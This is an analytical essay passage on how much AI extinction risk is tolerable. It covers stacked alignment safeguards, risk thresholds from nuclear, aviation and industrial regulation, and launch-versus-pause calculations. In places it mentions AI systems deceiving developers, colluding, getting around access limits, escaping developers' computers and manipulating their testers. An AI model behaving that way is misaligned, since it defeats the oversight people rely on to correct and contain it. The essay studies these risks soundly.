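The five probabilities multiply to 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog considers this optimistic but still finds the risk appalling. He separately estimates a chance of about 8% that people will deliberately use AI to cause such a catastrophe.

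In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms replies that the review commits what Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy", in which people make an event look unlikely by dividing it into many stages. They tend to give each stage a middling probability, overlook other possible routes to the event, and change their minds too little after imagining that a stage has gone badly. Harms shows that the same method can also make doom look likely. Someone could ask whether humanity will survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, decide that 99% sounds reasonable for any one year, and arrive at a 63% chance of doom.

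Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and argued that his figures already assume the earlier stages have failed, and that people can just as easily go wrong by forgetting to multiply. That is fair, so the dispute is about whether he adjusted the figures enough. Harms points out that the review's reasons for expecting better alignment methods include reinforcement learning and reading the AI's written reasoning. Both had already helped to justify the hope that ordinary training would be enough, so they should count for much less if ordinary training has failed.

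Changing two of the five estimates can roughly quadruple the risk. Suppose the failure of ordinary training suggests that alignment is hard, so the chance that better methods fail is 70% instead of 30%, and the chance that people fail to shut the technology down is 70% instead of 40%. The risk then rises from 2.6% to 10.6%.

Harms also lists routes to catastrophe that the five stages leave out. One power-hungry AI might hold humanity hostage even if most others were aligned, or people might gradually hand over control to compete. He also objects to treating a possible halt as a reason to think the risk is low, since the book is arguing for a halt. Without the shutdown stage, Bentham's Bulldog's figures give a risk of 6.5%, which is the more relevant number for judging whether present methods are adequate without a shutdown.

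The two men's calculations rest on different views of safety. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people die only if everything goes wrong. Harms says that in an alignment plan, as in cybersecurity, every part has to hold. Understanding 90% of a theorem doesn't make it 90% likely to be true, and checking 90% of a bank's software doesn't make its money safe.

Whether several imperfect measures are enough depends partly on whether each can work without the others. Five safeguards that could each prevent a disaster alone are far safer than any one of them, while a plan with five essential steps is weaker than its weakest step. If each step independently works 90% of the time, the whole plan works only 59% of the time. A developer's list of measures may not show whether they are separate safeguards or essential steps in one plan. For instance, a tool that detects scheming and a procedure for shutting down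 an AI may amount to a single safeguard that can fail in two ways, because the tool prevents nothing unless somebody acts on it, and nobody will use the procedure without a warning.

### Do alignment techniques fail together?

Dung and Mai examined how far real alignment techniques have the same weaknesses. They compared seven, three of which fit easily into the way companies already train AIs: human feedback, feedback from other AIs, and *weak-to-strong generalisation*, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger AI in the hope that it will outperform its supervisor.

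The other four are more varied. In *debate*, two AIs argue in front of a human judge. In *iterated amplification*, a person splits a hard task into pieces that weaker AIs can do, and developers use the results to train a stronger one. In *representation engineering*, developers find patterns inside an AI that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and adjust them. *Scientist AI* is a proposed system that explains things and answers questions but has no goals of its own.

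Dung and Mai then asked which of these might fail under each of seven conditions.

| Condition | Techniques that may fail |
|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI; perhaps debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; perhaps Scientist AI |
| AIs become deceptive early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
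| AIs collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; perhaps Scientist AI |
| Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes an AI misbehave widely | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging work isn't much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |

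The three techniques that are easiest to adopt share five of the seven weaknesses. A company that used all three would be much closer to the example's 18% than to its 2.7%, though Dung and Mai give no figure. Scientist AI has the fewest weaknesses, but companies have little reason to pay for it if it makes their products less capable. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to try it.

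They are most interested in combining debate with representation engineering, because at least one of the two should work under every condition except the last, which is the one Yudkowsky worries about most. However, nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model or that the two methods are compatible.

Dung and Mai acknowledge that their comparison is a first attempt. They chose the techniques and conditions themselves, and judged most of the combinations by reasoning, not experiment. Some of their judgements are shaky. For example, they say in their summary that deception and collusion aren't a problem for iterated amplification, but in their discussion they say that these might be. They also count a technique as vulnerable if it has any real chance of failing under a condition, so two techniques could share a weakness and still rarely fail together.

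Dung and Mai left out measures that don't try to align an AI, such as monitoring it, testing it for dangerous abilities and regulating its developer. Those may be the most useful additions, since a limit on what an AI can access doesn't depend on the AI having learned the right values. It does depend on the AI being unable to get around the limit, and a much more capable AI would also be better at getting around it. Several imperfect measures can therefore be enough for an AI that can't defeat them all in the same way, but the case for relying on the same measures weakens as AIs become more capable.

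## How small must the chance of catastrophe be?

No set of safeguards removes all the risk, so somebody has to decide how much may remain. A *risk threshold* is a stated limit on the probability of a harm of a given size over a given period or activity. "At most a one in a million chance of 1,000 deaths" isn't a usable limit, because it could mean per year, per model or per conversation.

### The same risk in different units

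People often state a risk without saying what period it covers. The Open University, for example, describes the risk of a British nuclear power station releasing radiation that kills 100 people as similar to the risk of dying on a 10-mile bicycle ride. The ride takes about an hour, but the Open University gives no period for the power station. It also compares an accident that kills 100 people with one that kills a single person.

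A correct risk figure can still mislead readers who don't notice what period it covers. Engineers who follow American bridge standards aim for about a 1 in 4,300 chance that a main component will prove too weak during a bridge's typical 75-year life. That is the same as about 1 in 320,000 per year, which sounds much stricter.

A strict limit on AI risk could be almost useless if it applies to the wrong unit, such as a single model. Suppose a regulator allows each new model a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and companies release 100 models a year. The chance of a catastrophe is then about 1% a year, or 9.5% over ten years. Humanity would face nearly the 10% risk that the three advisers argued about, even if every developer stayed within the limit.

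The strictness of a limit also depends on how many causes of harm it covers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American rocket launches. Regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each from explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They now allow 100 in a million from all three together, which is about as strict because the old limits added up to 90 in a million.

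Yearly averages can hide short periods of danger. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear plants, states its main safety goals as yearly averages. An NRC paper (1998) suggested adding a goal for temporary conditions in which a reactor is much riskier than usual. An AI developer would have the same problem if most of a year's risk came in the first week after it switched on a more capable model.

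### What other industries allow

One of the three advisers borrowed aviation's limit of a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, applies that limit separately to each kind of catastrophic system failure. A failure is catastrophic if several people die, usually with the loss of the plane.

British officials worked out this figure in the 1960s while certifying Concorde. They put the chance of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours and guessed that 10% of such accidents came from faults in the plane's systems. That gave a limit of one in ten million per hour for all the systems together. They then assumed that a plane had no more than 100 kinds of catastrophic system failure and gave each an equal share of that limit, or one in a billion per hour. No one has derived the figure more rigorously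 since, but regulators have kept it because planes designed this way have proved acceptably safe.

The adviser who used this limit was therefore too harsh, because he compared the AI plan's total risk with the limit for one kind of failure. The plan's hourly risk is about ten times the limit for all of a plane's systems, not a thousand times. The plan still exceeds that limit. Everyone on Earth would also face the AI risk constantly, whereas passengers leave a plane after a few hours.

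Besides a low calculated probability, the FAA requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, and it doesn't accept the calculation if experience suggests that the failure can happen. These rules may be more useful for AI than the numerical limit. A developer whose only protection was the model's good behaviour would break the single-failure rule, however small it thought the risk was.

The NRC sets its goals relative to other dangers. For an average person living near a nuclear plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. If other accidents killed one person in 2,000 each year, the plant could add a yearly risk of one in 2 million. The NRC has a matching goal for cancer. Both goals are policy statements rather than regulations, although they have influenced the regulations.

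An NRC advisory committee also suggested a goal of 1 in 10,000 a year for damage to a reactor's core, which can happen without killing anyone (NRC 2000). Regulators could similarly limit how often AI models escape from their developers' computers, even if no one is hurt. Escapes would be easier to count than extinctions, but someone would still have to judge how often an escape would lead to something worse.

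Under *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), an activity that benefits society may impose at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death on any member of the public. The limit for workers is 1 in 1,000. HSE considers a yearly risk of one in a million broadly acceptable for either group. The upper limits rarely matter in practice because most industries are much safer. Even in construction, about 1 in 21,000 workers died at work in 1999/2000.

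### As low as reasonably practicable

If a risk falls between the upper limit and the broadly acceptable level, a British company has to keep it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. It must adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, explained how inspectors should apply this to sites that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals. The operator had to say what more it could do to reduce the risk and why it hadn't done so.

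Suppose a new valve would halve the chance of an accident that kills 100 people, from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 20,000. Over 20 years, the valve would prevent 0.1 expected deaths. HSE valued preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008, so the benefit would be £165,000. The operator couldn't refuse to buy the valve just because it cost £200,000. The guidance mentions a suggestion that operators facing the most serious risks should pay up to ten times the benefit, which here would be £1.65 million.

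Applied to human extinction, this rule would be extremely demanding, because hardly any safety measure would be too expensive. A measure that reduced the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000 would prevent 800,000 expected deaths. At HSE's 2008 value, that is worth £1.3 trillion, even before multiplying by ten.

But "practicable" leaves room for argument. A company might say that it can't practicably delay a release because a rival would overtake it. And if nobody knew how to reduce a 10% risk of extinction any further, ALARP alone would let the company proceed. British regulators avoid this problem by also setting an upper limit on risk. HSE rules out any activity above that limit, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it.

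### How limits tighten as deaths rise

A limit on the risk to each person can miss the danger of a single accident that kills many people. HSE therefore has a separate limit for major industrial sites. It considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if the estimated chance is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers decided that the risk was just tolerable after some improvements.

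An accident that kills exactly 50 people once in 5,000 years causes 0.01 expected deaths a year. HSE's ALARP guidance extends the limit to larger accidents by keeping that number constant, so an accident that kills twice as many people has to be half as likely. The US Bureau of Reclamation uses the same kind of rule in its guidelines for dams.

Some regulators are stricter about large accidents. Koessler and colleagues report that the Dutch limit for nuclear plants is 10<sup>−5</sup>/N² a year for an accident that kills 10 × N people. An accident that kills ten times as many people therefore has to be a hundred times less likely.

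| Deaths in one accident | British limit, extended (per year) | Dutch nuclear limit (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The Dutch rule makes sense if a disaster is worse than the sum of its deaths, for instance because it destroys a whole town. But it implies that a country should spend more to save someone from a large accident than from a small one. In its guidance, HSE preferred to count expected deaths, since research had cast doubt on giving large accidents extra weight.

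The limits vary even more across other industries and countries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion. A British rule for transporting dangerous substances set the unacceptable chance of such an accident at one in 10,000 a year, while a Swiss rule for tunnels and fixed installations set it at one in a billion. Anyone who says AI should be as safe as other industries can therefore choose between official limits that differ by a factor of 100,000.

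### A limit for human extinction

With eight billion people alive, the extended British limit would allow about a 1 in 800 billion chance of extinction a year, and the Dutch rule about 1 in 64 billion trillion. No test or argument could show that an AI system met either limit.

These figures stretch the rules much too far. HSE says that its 50-death limit applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, so it can hardly settle how much risk of extinction is tolerable. Ministers were judging one group of installations, and extending the limit to extinction multiplies the deaths they had in mind by 160 million.

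It isn't even clear whether the resulting limit is too high or too low. It may be too high because extinction would leave nobody to recover and would prevent every future birth, so counting eight billion deaths may understate how bad it would be. It may be too low because it may be far below the risk that people already face from nature. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, which doesn't rule out a natural extinction risk of, say, one in a million a year. If AI were allowed to add 0.1% to that risk, as in the American nuclear goals, the limit would be one in a billion a year.

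HSE's limit on the risk to each person is easier to apply because it doesn't have to be extended. Extinction caused by an AI would kill everyone, so each person's chance of dying this way is the same as the chance of extinction.

| Rule applied to extinction | Highest chance per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| British limit for each member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
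| British "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| 0.1% of the invented natural risk | 1 in a billion | 8 |
| British 50-death limit, extended | 1 in 800 billion | 0.01 |

The strictest and most lenient rules in the table come from the same British document and differ by a factor of 80 million. The advisers' plan fails even the most lenient one, because a 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, a hundred times the British limit for a member of the public. Applying that limit to extinction means treating the death of everyone as no worse than the same number of separate deaths, and HSE says that concern about wider harm to society often matters more. So a chance of extinction above 1 in 10,000 a year would be very hard to defend by ordinary public safety standards. People can reasonably disagree about how much lower the limit should be.

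Even if a developer rejected every number in the table, it would still need to know which chances of catastrophe were small enough to ignore. HSE believes that society finds some consequences too extreme to risk, however unlikely they are, and extinction is an obvious candidate. But a literal ban on such risks would forbid almost any activity, because someone can usually imagine a tiny chance that it leads to disaster.

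### Limiting risk or limiting capability

Koessler and colleagues think AI regulation should draw on risk thresholds, although they don't propose a number. Most developers instead use capability thresholds, which are easier to apply because testing what a model can do is easier than estimating risk. But capability is only a rough guide to risk. For example, the danger from a model that can help make biological weapons also depends on how many people would try to use it that way and how well society could defend itself.

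They propose using the risk threshold to set the capability threshold. Suppose a government allows AI to add at most 0.001 successful biological attacks a year, or one every thousand years. Suppose also that analysts think a model able to guide amateurs through making a pathogen would lead two more groups a year to attempt an attack, each with a 1% chance of success. That is 0.02 extra successful attacks a year, so the developer needs safeguards that stop 95% of these attacks before it releases any model with that ability. Without the risk threshold, the developer would know that it needed safeguards but not how good they had to be.

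This method's weakness is that its answer depends on the estimates. If 20 groups tried to attack instead of two, the safeguards would have to stop 99.5% of the attacks. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions for now, but not determine them. Developers would mostly rely on capability thresholds until risk estimates became more reliable.

Koessler and colleagues still see several advantages in stating a risk threshold. It lets a company compare different dangers in the same unit, whereas separate capability thresholds might accidentally allow far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. It also leaves the company free to find better safeguards. A company that must state its limit beforehand can't look at an estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable. It could still produce a lower estimate, so they suggest that regulators check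 the estimates or require outside assessors.

This method is much weaker for loss of control. Analysts can look at past terrorist groups to estimate how many would attempt a biological attack, but they have no past AI takeovers from which to estimate how a model's abilities affect the chance of one. Koessler and colleagues also say that for dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, a limit should usually cover only the risk that AI adds. A takeover by a rogue AI is a new danger, so the limit has to cover the whole risk.

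Some experts have doubts about borrowing numbers from older industries. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, discussed the question with nuclear and aviation specialists at the AI Action Summit. According to a post on its AI website, also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, some participants said that the risks of AI systems are hard to estimate because the systems keep changing, have little history of accidents and can be used for almost anything. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it.

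That reply is a good reason to start discussing limits for AI, but it doesn't justify copying the nuclear ones. HSE's *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1992) similarly argues that different industries may need different limits, but that all of them need to be clear about the size of their risks and the limits that apply.

### Who may accept a risk for everyone?

Participants at the OECD meeting also warned that a precise number can hide a value judgement. We can calculate how many deaths a limit allows, but not whether those deaths are acceptable, so it matters who chooses the limit.

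Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more right to set the threshold than companies do. A company earns money from a release, while much of the harm would fall on other people. The experts surveyed in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They saw conflicts of interest as a problem and worried that companies would underestimate risks to stay below the limits. They didn't agree on how to justify a particular threshold.

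The survey had 166 participants, many of them from the OECD's own network of experts, so it doesn't show how much risk the public would accept. The researchers also held a public consultation, but those who responded may not be typical of the public. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never explicitly asked whether thresholds were appropriate, which may have implied that thresholds were desirable.

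Regulators sometimes infer what risks people will accept from the risks they already take, such as driving. But drivers choose to drive and benefit from it. People also care about more than the number of deaths. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began licensing companies that run certain outdoor activities for young people. The Health and Safety Executive's records showed that such deaths were rare, but the public expected a very high standard of care from anyone who took children on dangerous trips. An AI company that claimed its risk was lower than that of driving might get a similar response.

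Requiring everyone's consent wouldn't work either, because any one of eight billion people could block a technology, including one that would save many lives. Democracies usually let elected representatives decide instead. The *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues*, which covers Britain's process industries, describes how Parliament does this for major hazards, with advice from experts and from people who may benefit or be harmed. The government should also state its limit openly. The NRC published its safety goals partly to improve public understanding and confidence (Chilk 1990, *SECY-89-102*).

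A majority could still vote to impose a terrible risk on everyone else. HSE's limit on the risk to each person offers some protection against this, because it normally applies no matter how much others would benefit. A country could set a fixed limit to protect each person and let its elected government decide how much lower the risk should be.

This is harder to apply to extinction because the risk crosses borders. British ministers could accept the risk at Canvey Island on behalf of residents who could vote them out. An American company's AI could kill people in Kenya and Peru, who can't vote out the American government. An international agreement would give more of these people a say, though it would still leave out those whose governments don't represent them and everyone not yet born.

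## Does the cost of waiting justify a lower bar?

A fixed limit on risk does not depend on what will happen if nobody builds the system. People who want a lower bar for AI usually prefer the comparative standard, under which a proposal need only be better than the likely alternative. They say that advanced AI could save many lives and protect humanity from other dangers, and that less careful developers will go ahead if careful ones wait.

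### When is waiting safer?

Suppose a developer could launch a superintelligence now with a 10% risk of extinction, or spend ten years on safety and then launch it with a 4% risk. Waiting sounds much safer, but a war or an engineered pandemic might wipe out humanity in the meantime. Let p be the risk of launching now, q the risk after a delay of T years, and h the yearly risk from everything else. The chance of surviving both the delay and the later launch is (1 − h)<sup>T</sup>(1 − q), so launching now is safer only if

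p < 1 − (1 − h)<sup>T</sup>(1 − q).

If h is 0.1%, waiting carries a total risk of about 5.0%, and the developer should wait. If h is 1%, waiting carries a total risk of about 13.2%, and the developer should launch. The two choices are equally risky when h is about 0.64%. With a background risk that high, humanity would have nearly a 50% chance of dying out within a century without superintelligence. Natural disasters can't account for that much risk, so nearly all of it would have to come from dangers people create.

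The rule also assumes that a successful launch ends every other danger. If AI removed only half of a 1% yearly risk, launching now would carry a 14.4% risk over the ten years, and waiting would be safer. Some critics also say that no present danger requires superintelligence to solve it. If people can protect themselves against pandemics and nuclear war in other ways while they wait, h should include only the risk that would remain.

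According to Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would tolerate up to a 2% chance of extinction from AI because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. In Binder's model, people should keep waiting as long as another year raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than the yearly background risk. Suppose the background risk is 0.5% and safety work cuts the launch risk by a tenth each year. Waiting another year is then worthwhile at a 10% launch risk, because it raises the chance of success from 90% to 91%, but not at a 4% launch risk, where it raises the chance only from 96% to 96.4%.

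A comparative standard can therefore permit a risk hundreds of times higher than the British limit for a member of the public. That result depends heavily on h, which nobody can measure.

### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

AI could also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) asked how much risk of extinction that would justify. In his first model, using advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times the average person's yearly consumption. A 1% chance of losing everything is then as bad as losing 6% of consumption, so the 10% gain is worth it. If the yearly risk were 2%, it would be as bad as losing 12%, and people shouldn't use the AI at all. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the tradeoff.

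Even if the annual risk of extinction is only 1%, people should eventually stop using the AI, because as they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. If each doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, they should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. But if each doubling improves life by only half as much as the previous one, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% risk.

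Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live 100 years on average. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting for three possible benefits.

| Value of each further doubling of consumption | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and 200-year lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the same as the last | 35% | 93% | 57% |
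| Half as much as the last | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the middle row, even infinite consumption would make life only about a sixth better than it is now, so it doesn't justify much more risk than 10% growth does. Longer lives justify far more risk, because a gain in life expectancy directly offsets the chance of losing one's life. The economic argument for accepting a high risk therefore depends mostly on medicine, unless people keep benefiting a lot from more wealth as they get richer.

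In Jones's model, caring more about the future can either lower or raise the extinction risk worth accepting from AI. If AI brings only wealth, the tolerable risk falls towards zero, because extinction would destroy so much. If AI also halves death rates, the tolerable risk can exceed 90%, because every later generation would live longer. But these results come from comparing using AI now with never using it. If people could get the same medical benefits after waiting a century, nearly all of those generations would still live longer.

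Jones acknowledges that his model omits safety work, and that it may be best to delay until such work can't reduce the risk any further. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended the model to allow for pauses, and after a correction to the code, a pause is the better choice in some cases. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, and he says that this view could justify a lower limit on acceptable risk.

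### Surgery for a fatal condition

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026), a philosopher who did much to make AI risk a serious subject, argues for accepting a good deal of that risk. He compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else alive today will die too unless medicine changes radically.

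He supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence could keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds, so that they would live about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately would raise life expectancy if the chance that everyone dies is below 97%, because even a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

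Those figures compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom also considers delaying the launch, and his basic model assumes each person has a 2.5% chance of dying in each year of waiting. If the launch risk starts at 20% and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, people should wait about eight months. If it starts at 50%, they should wait more than nine years. If it starts at 10%, his formula would justify no delay unless safety work could cut the risk by about a fifth each year.

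The 2.5% annual death rate is too high for evaluating a short delay. Bostrom gets it by spreading each person's death evenly over time, with an average of 40 years to go, but most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. At 170,000 deaths a day, only about 0.8% of people die each year. At that rate, his formula would justify waiting on a 10% risk if safety work could cut the risk by about 6% a year.

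When the risk is high and safety work is slow, the results also depend heavily on how the model values future years of life. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by only 1% of its value each year. In the basic model, people should launch immediately. If they value each later year of life 3% less than the one before, they should wait 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, they should again launch immediately. If, in addition, extra years are worth less the more of them a person has, they should wait more than four years. Bostrom's results vary less when safety work is fast. If it halves the risk each year, the best delay is at most about five years in all of these versions.

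### Future people and consent

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only the interests of people alive now. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he wouldn't endorse this as a complete view of ethics, but thought it could be one part of a better one.

Whether we count people not yet born can determine the answer. In the earlier example, launching now carries a 10% risk and launching in ten years carries a 4% risk. Suppose a successful launch would stop people dying. Launching now would cause 800 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive today. If the world waited, about 620 million of them would die in the meantime and the later launch would add about 300 million expected deaths, so launching now would cause fewer deaths. But if we also count the next eight billion people who would otherwise be born, waiting is better, because it would lose about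 1.2 billion expected lives while launching now would lose 1.6 billion.

Waiting can also be the better choice when we count only people alive today. If AI prevented only half of the deaths during those ten years, launching now would lead to almost 1.1 billion deaths. Preventing half seems more realistic, since new treatments take time to test and reach everybody.

One critic in the discussion objected that earlier generations could have used Bostrom's reasoning to gamble everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Under the simple model, a 2% chance of success would not justify the gamble, but a 4% chance would. If people had taken such a gamble in 1400, they would probably have died out, and nobody alive today would have been born.

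Another commenter defended the focus on living people. Most people care far more about their families than about distant descendants, and in one survey, people asked straightforwardly about extinction didn't find it uniquely bad. These attitudes may explain why governments spend little on preventing extinction, but they don't show that future people should count for nothing. Counting even just the next few generations changes the calculation above.

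Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, objects that Bostrom also ignores what living people want. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström says that if you asked ordinary people what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, most would find the question absurd. He wants a solid majority of the world's population, though not everyone, to consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

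The surgery comparison is weakest on consent, because a dying patient can choose an operation without imposing it on healthy people. Bostrom acknowledges that people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable, but one launch would put both groups at risk. He replied in the discussion that his analysis could inform a decision regardless of who makes it. That is reasonable, but it means a favourable calculation isn't permission for a company to launch.

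Bostrom also says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. Critics expected people to overlook this. In *Import AI 445* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, headed his summary "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

### If careful developers wait

Some developers argue that they should go ahead because a less careful rival will if they don't. Anthropic made this argument when it changed its safety policy in 2026. In the formula, the risk from the rival is part of h. If the rival has a 3% chance each year of launching a system with a 30% extinction risk, it adds about 0.9% a year to h. That alone would be enough to favour launching now at a 10% risk over waiting for the risk to fall to 4%.

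But launching first helps only if it stops the rival or protects people from the rival's system. If both companies launch and their risks are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 37%, higher than the 30% from the rival alone. A developer that relies on this argument therefore has to explain how its own launch would reduce the danger from others, not just show that it is more careful than they are. For example, it might use its AI to find better safety methods and share them.

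Every developer can also make the same argument about the others. Häggström describes how OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and how the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI, but they can't all be the most careful company. Suppose two developers could each launch at a 10% risk after careful work, but each expects the other to rush ahead at 30%. Either could then justify rushing at 25%. If both do, each was right to expect the other to rush, and both launch at 25% instead of the 10% they could have achieved.

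Häggström compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly but both end up worse off when they do. The comparison fits if the companies mainly want money or power. If they mainly want to avoid a catastrophe, each would prefer that both waited, but neither can trust the other to do so. A company that sincerely blames its rivals should therefore be willing to say when it would stop and to let outsiders check that it has.

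The argument is much less useful to governments. A company may be unable to stop its competitors, but a government can regulate the companies in its jurisdiction, so it can't use the risk one takes to excuse the risk another takes. It can still point to companies abroad, but then it has to compare the risk with what an international agreement could achieve.

### Should a pause have to pass the same test?

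People who defend a pause often ask whether an alignment technique could fail but assume that governments would enforce a treaty properly. Their opponents often do the reverse. MacAskill, for example, dismissed a worldwide ban as extremely unlikely, though the safety research he supports may not succeed either. Both kinds of proposal should be held to the same standard on feasibility and side effects.

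Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to less scrupulous companies or countries, or into military projects exempt from the rules. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so AI could advance dangerously fast once the pause ended. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to try again. Strict enforcement could push the world towards totalitarianism, and a temporary pause could become permanent.

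The problems with a pause depend on who imposes it. A leading company could use its lead for extra safety work, which needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up, but Bostrom says current leads are only a few months. A government could impose a longer pause, with more risk of bad rules or military exemptions. An international ban could stop work everywhere, but only if countries could detect cheating, and it would be the hardest kind of pause to end.

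Suppose a ten-year pause would carry a 5% total risk if it held and a 30% risk if it collapsed. To beat a plan with a 10% risk, the pause would need about an 80% chance of holding. But if the alternative were an uncontrolled race with a 30% risk, even a small chance of holding would make the pause worthwhile. If a failed pause raised the risk of the race to 35%, the pause would need about a 17% chance of holding. So critics who argue that a pause will probably fail also have to say what would happen without one, and how much worse a failed attempt would leave things.

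A pause also has to make AI safer. If q is no lower than p, waiting only adds other dangers. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, because researchers can then study that system and use it in their work. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

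This plan puts the pause at the most dangerous time. Rivals may be only months behind, and the developer will be under great pressure to launch. Häggström also points out that a company's staff have to use a model to test it, and a sufficiently persuasive model might manipulate them. The plan is therefore adequate only if developers can contain the system while they study it and are willing not to launch it if the tests go badly. An earlier pause would avoid those dangers but might produce less useful research.

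It is still reasonable to require less evidence for a pause than for a launch, because people can usually end a pause that goes badly, but nobody can undo extinction. This reason is weaker if the pause lasts indefinitely or gives its enforcers power that nobody can take back, so supporters should say from the start how it would end. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date, although Bostrom thinks they would eventually want somebody to build superintelligence. To lift such a treaty, governments would have to agree on how safe a system must be, the same question they would face without a pause.

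## How should a threshold be set when the probabilities are themselves in doubt?

The cases for launching and for waiting both depend on probabilities that nobody has measured. Most safety rules don't have this problem. An insurer can estimate the odds of a house fire from thousands of past fires, so it faces *risk* in the narrow sense. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) distinguishes risk, which people can measure at least to some extent, from *uncertainty*, which they can't. The first satellite insurers faced uncertainty because they had few past launches to learn from, though they knew how rockets tend to fail.

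*Deep uncertainty* is worse, because experts can't agree on the right model of the danger or on the probabilities to put in it. Future AI systems fall under this heading partly because they have no accident record. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adds that the analysis of AI risk has large gaps, that some people in the field know much more than others, and that developers can barely explain why a model made a particular decision. It predicts that this ignorance will last as long as developers build AI the way they do now.

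Experts also disagree about how events will unfold. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025. The researchers mostly expected AI agents to get better at coding and mathematics until the agents could develop AI by themselves. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

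### How far apart are the estimates?

In a survey from December 2024, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that a quarter of them said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of the previous year's answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

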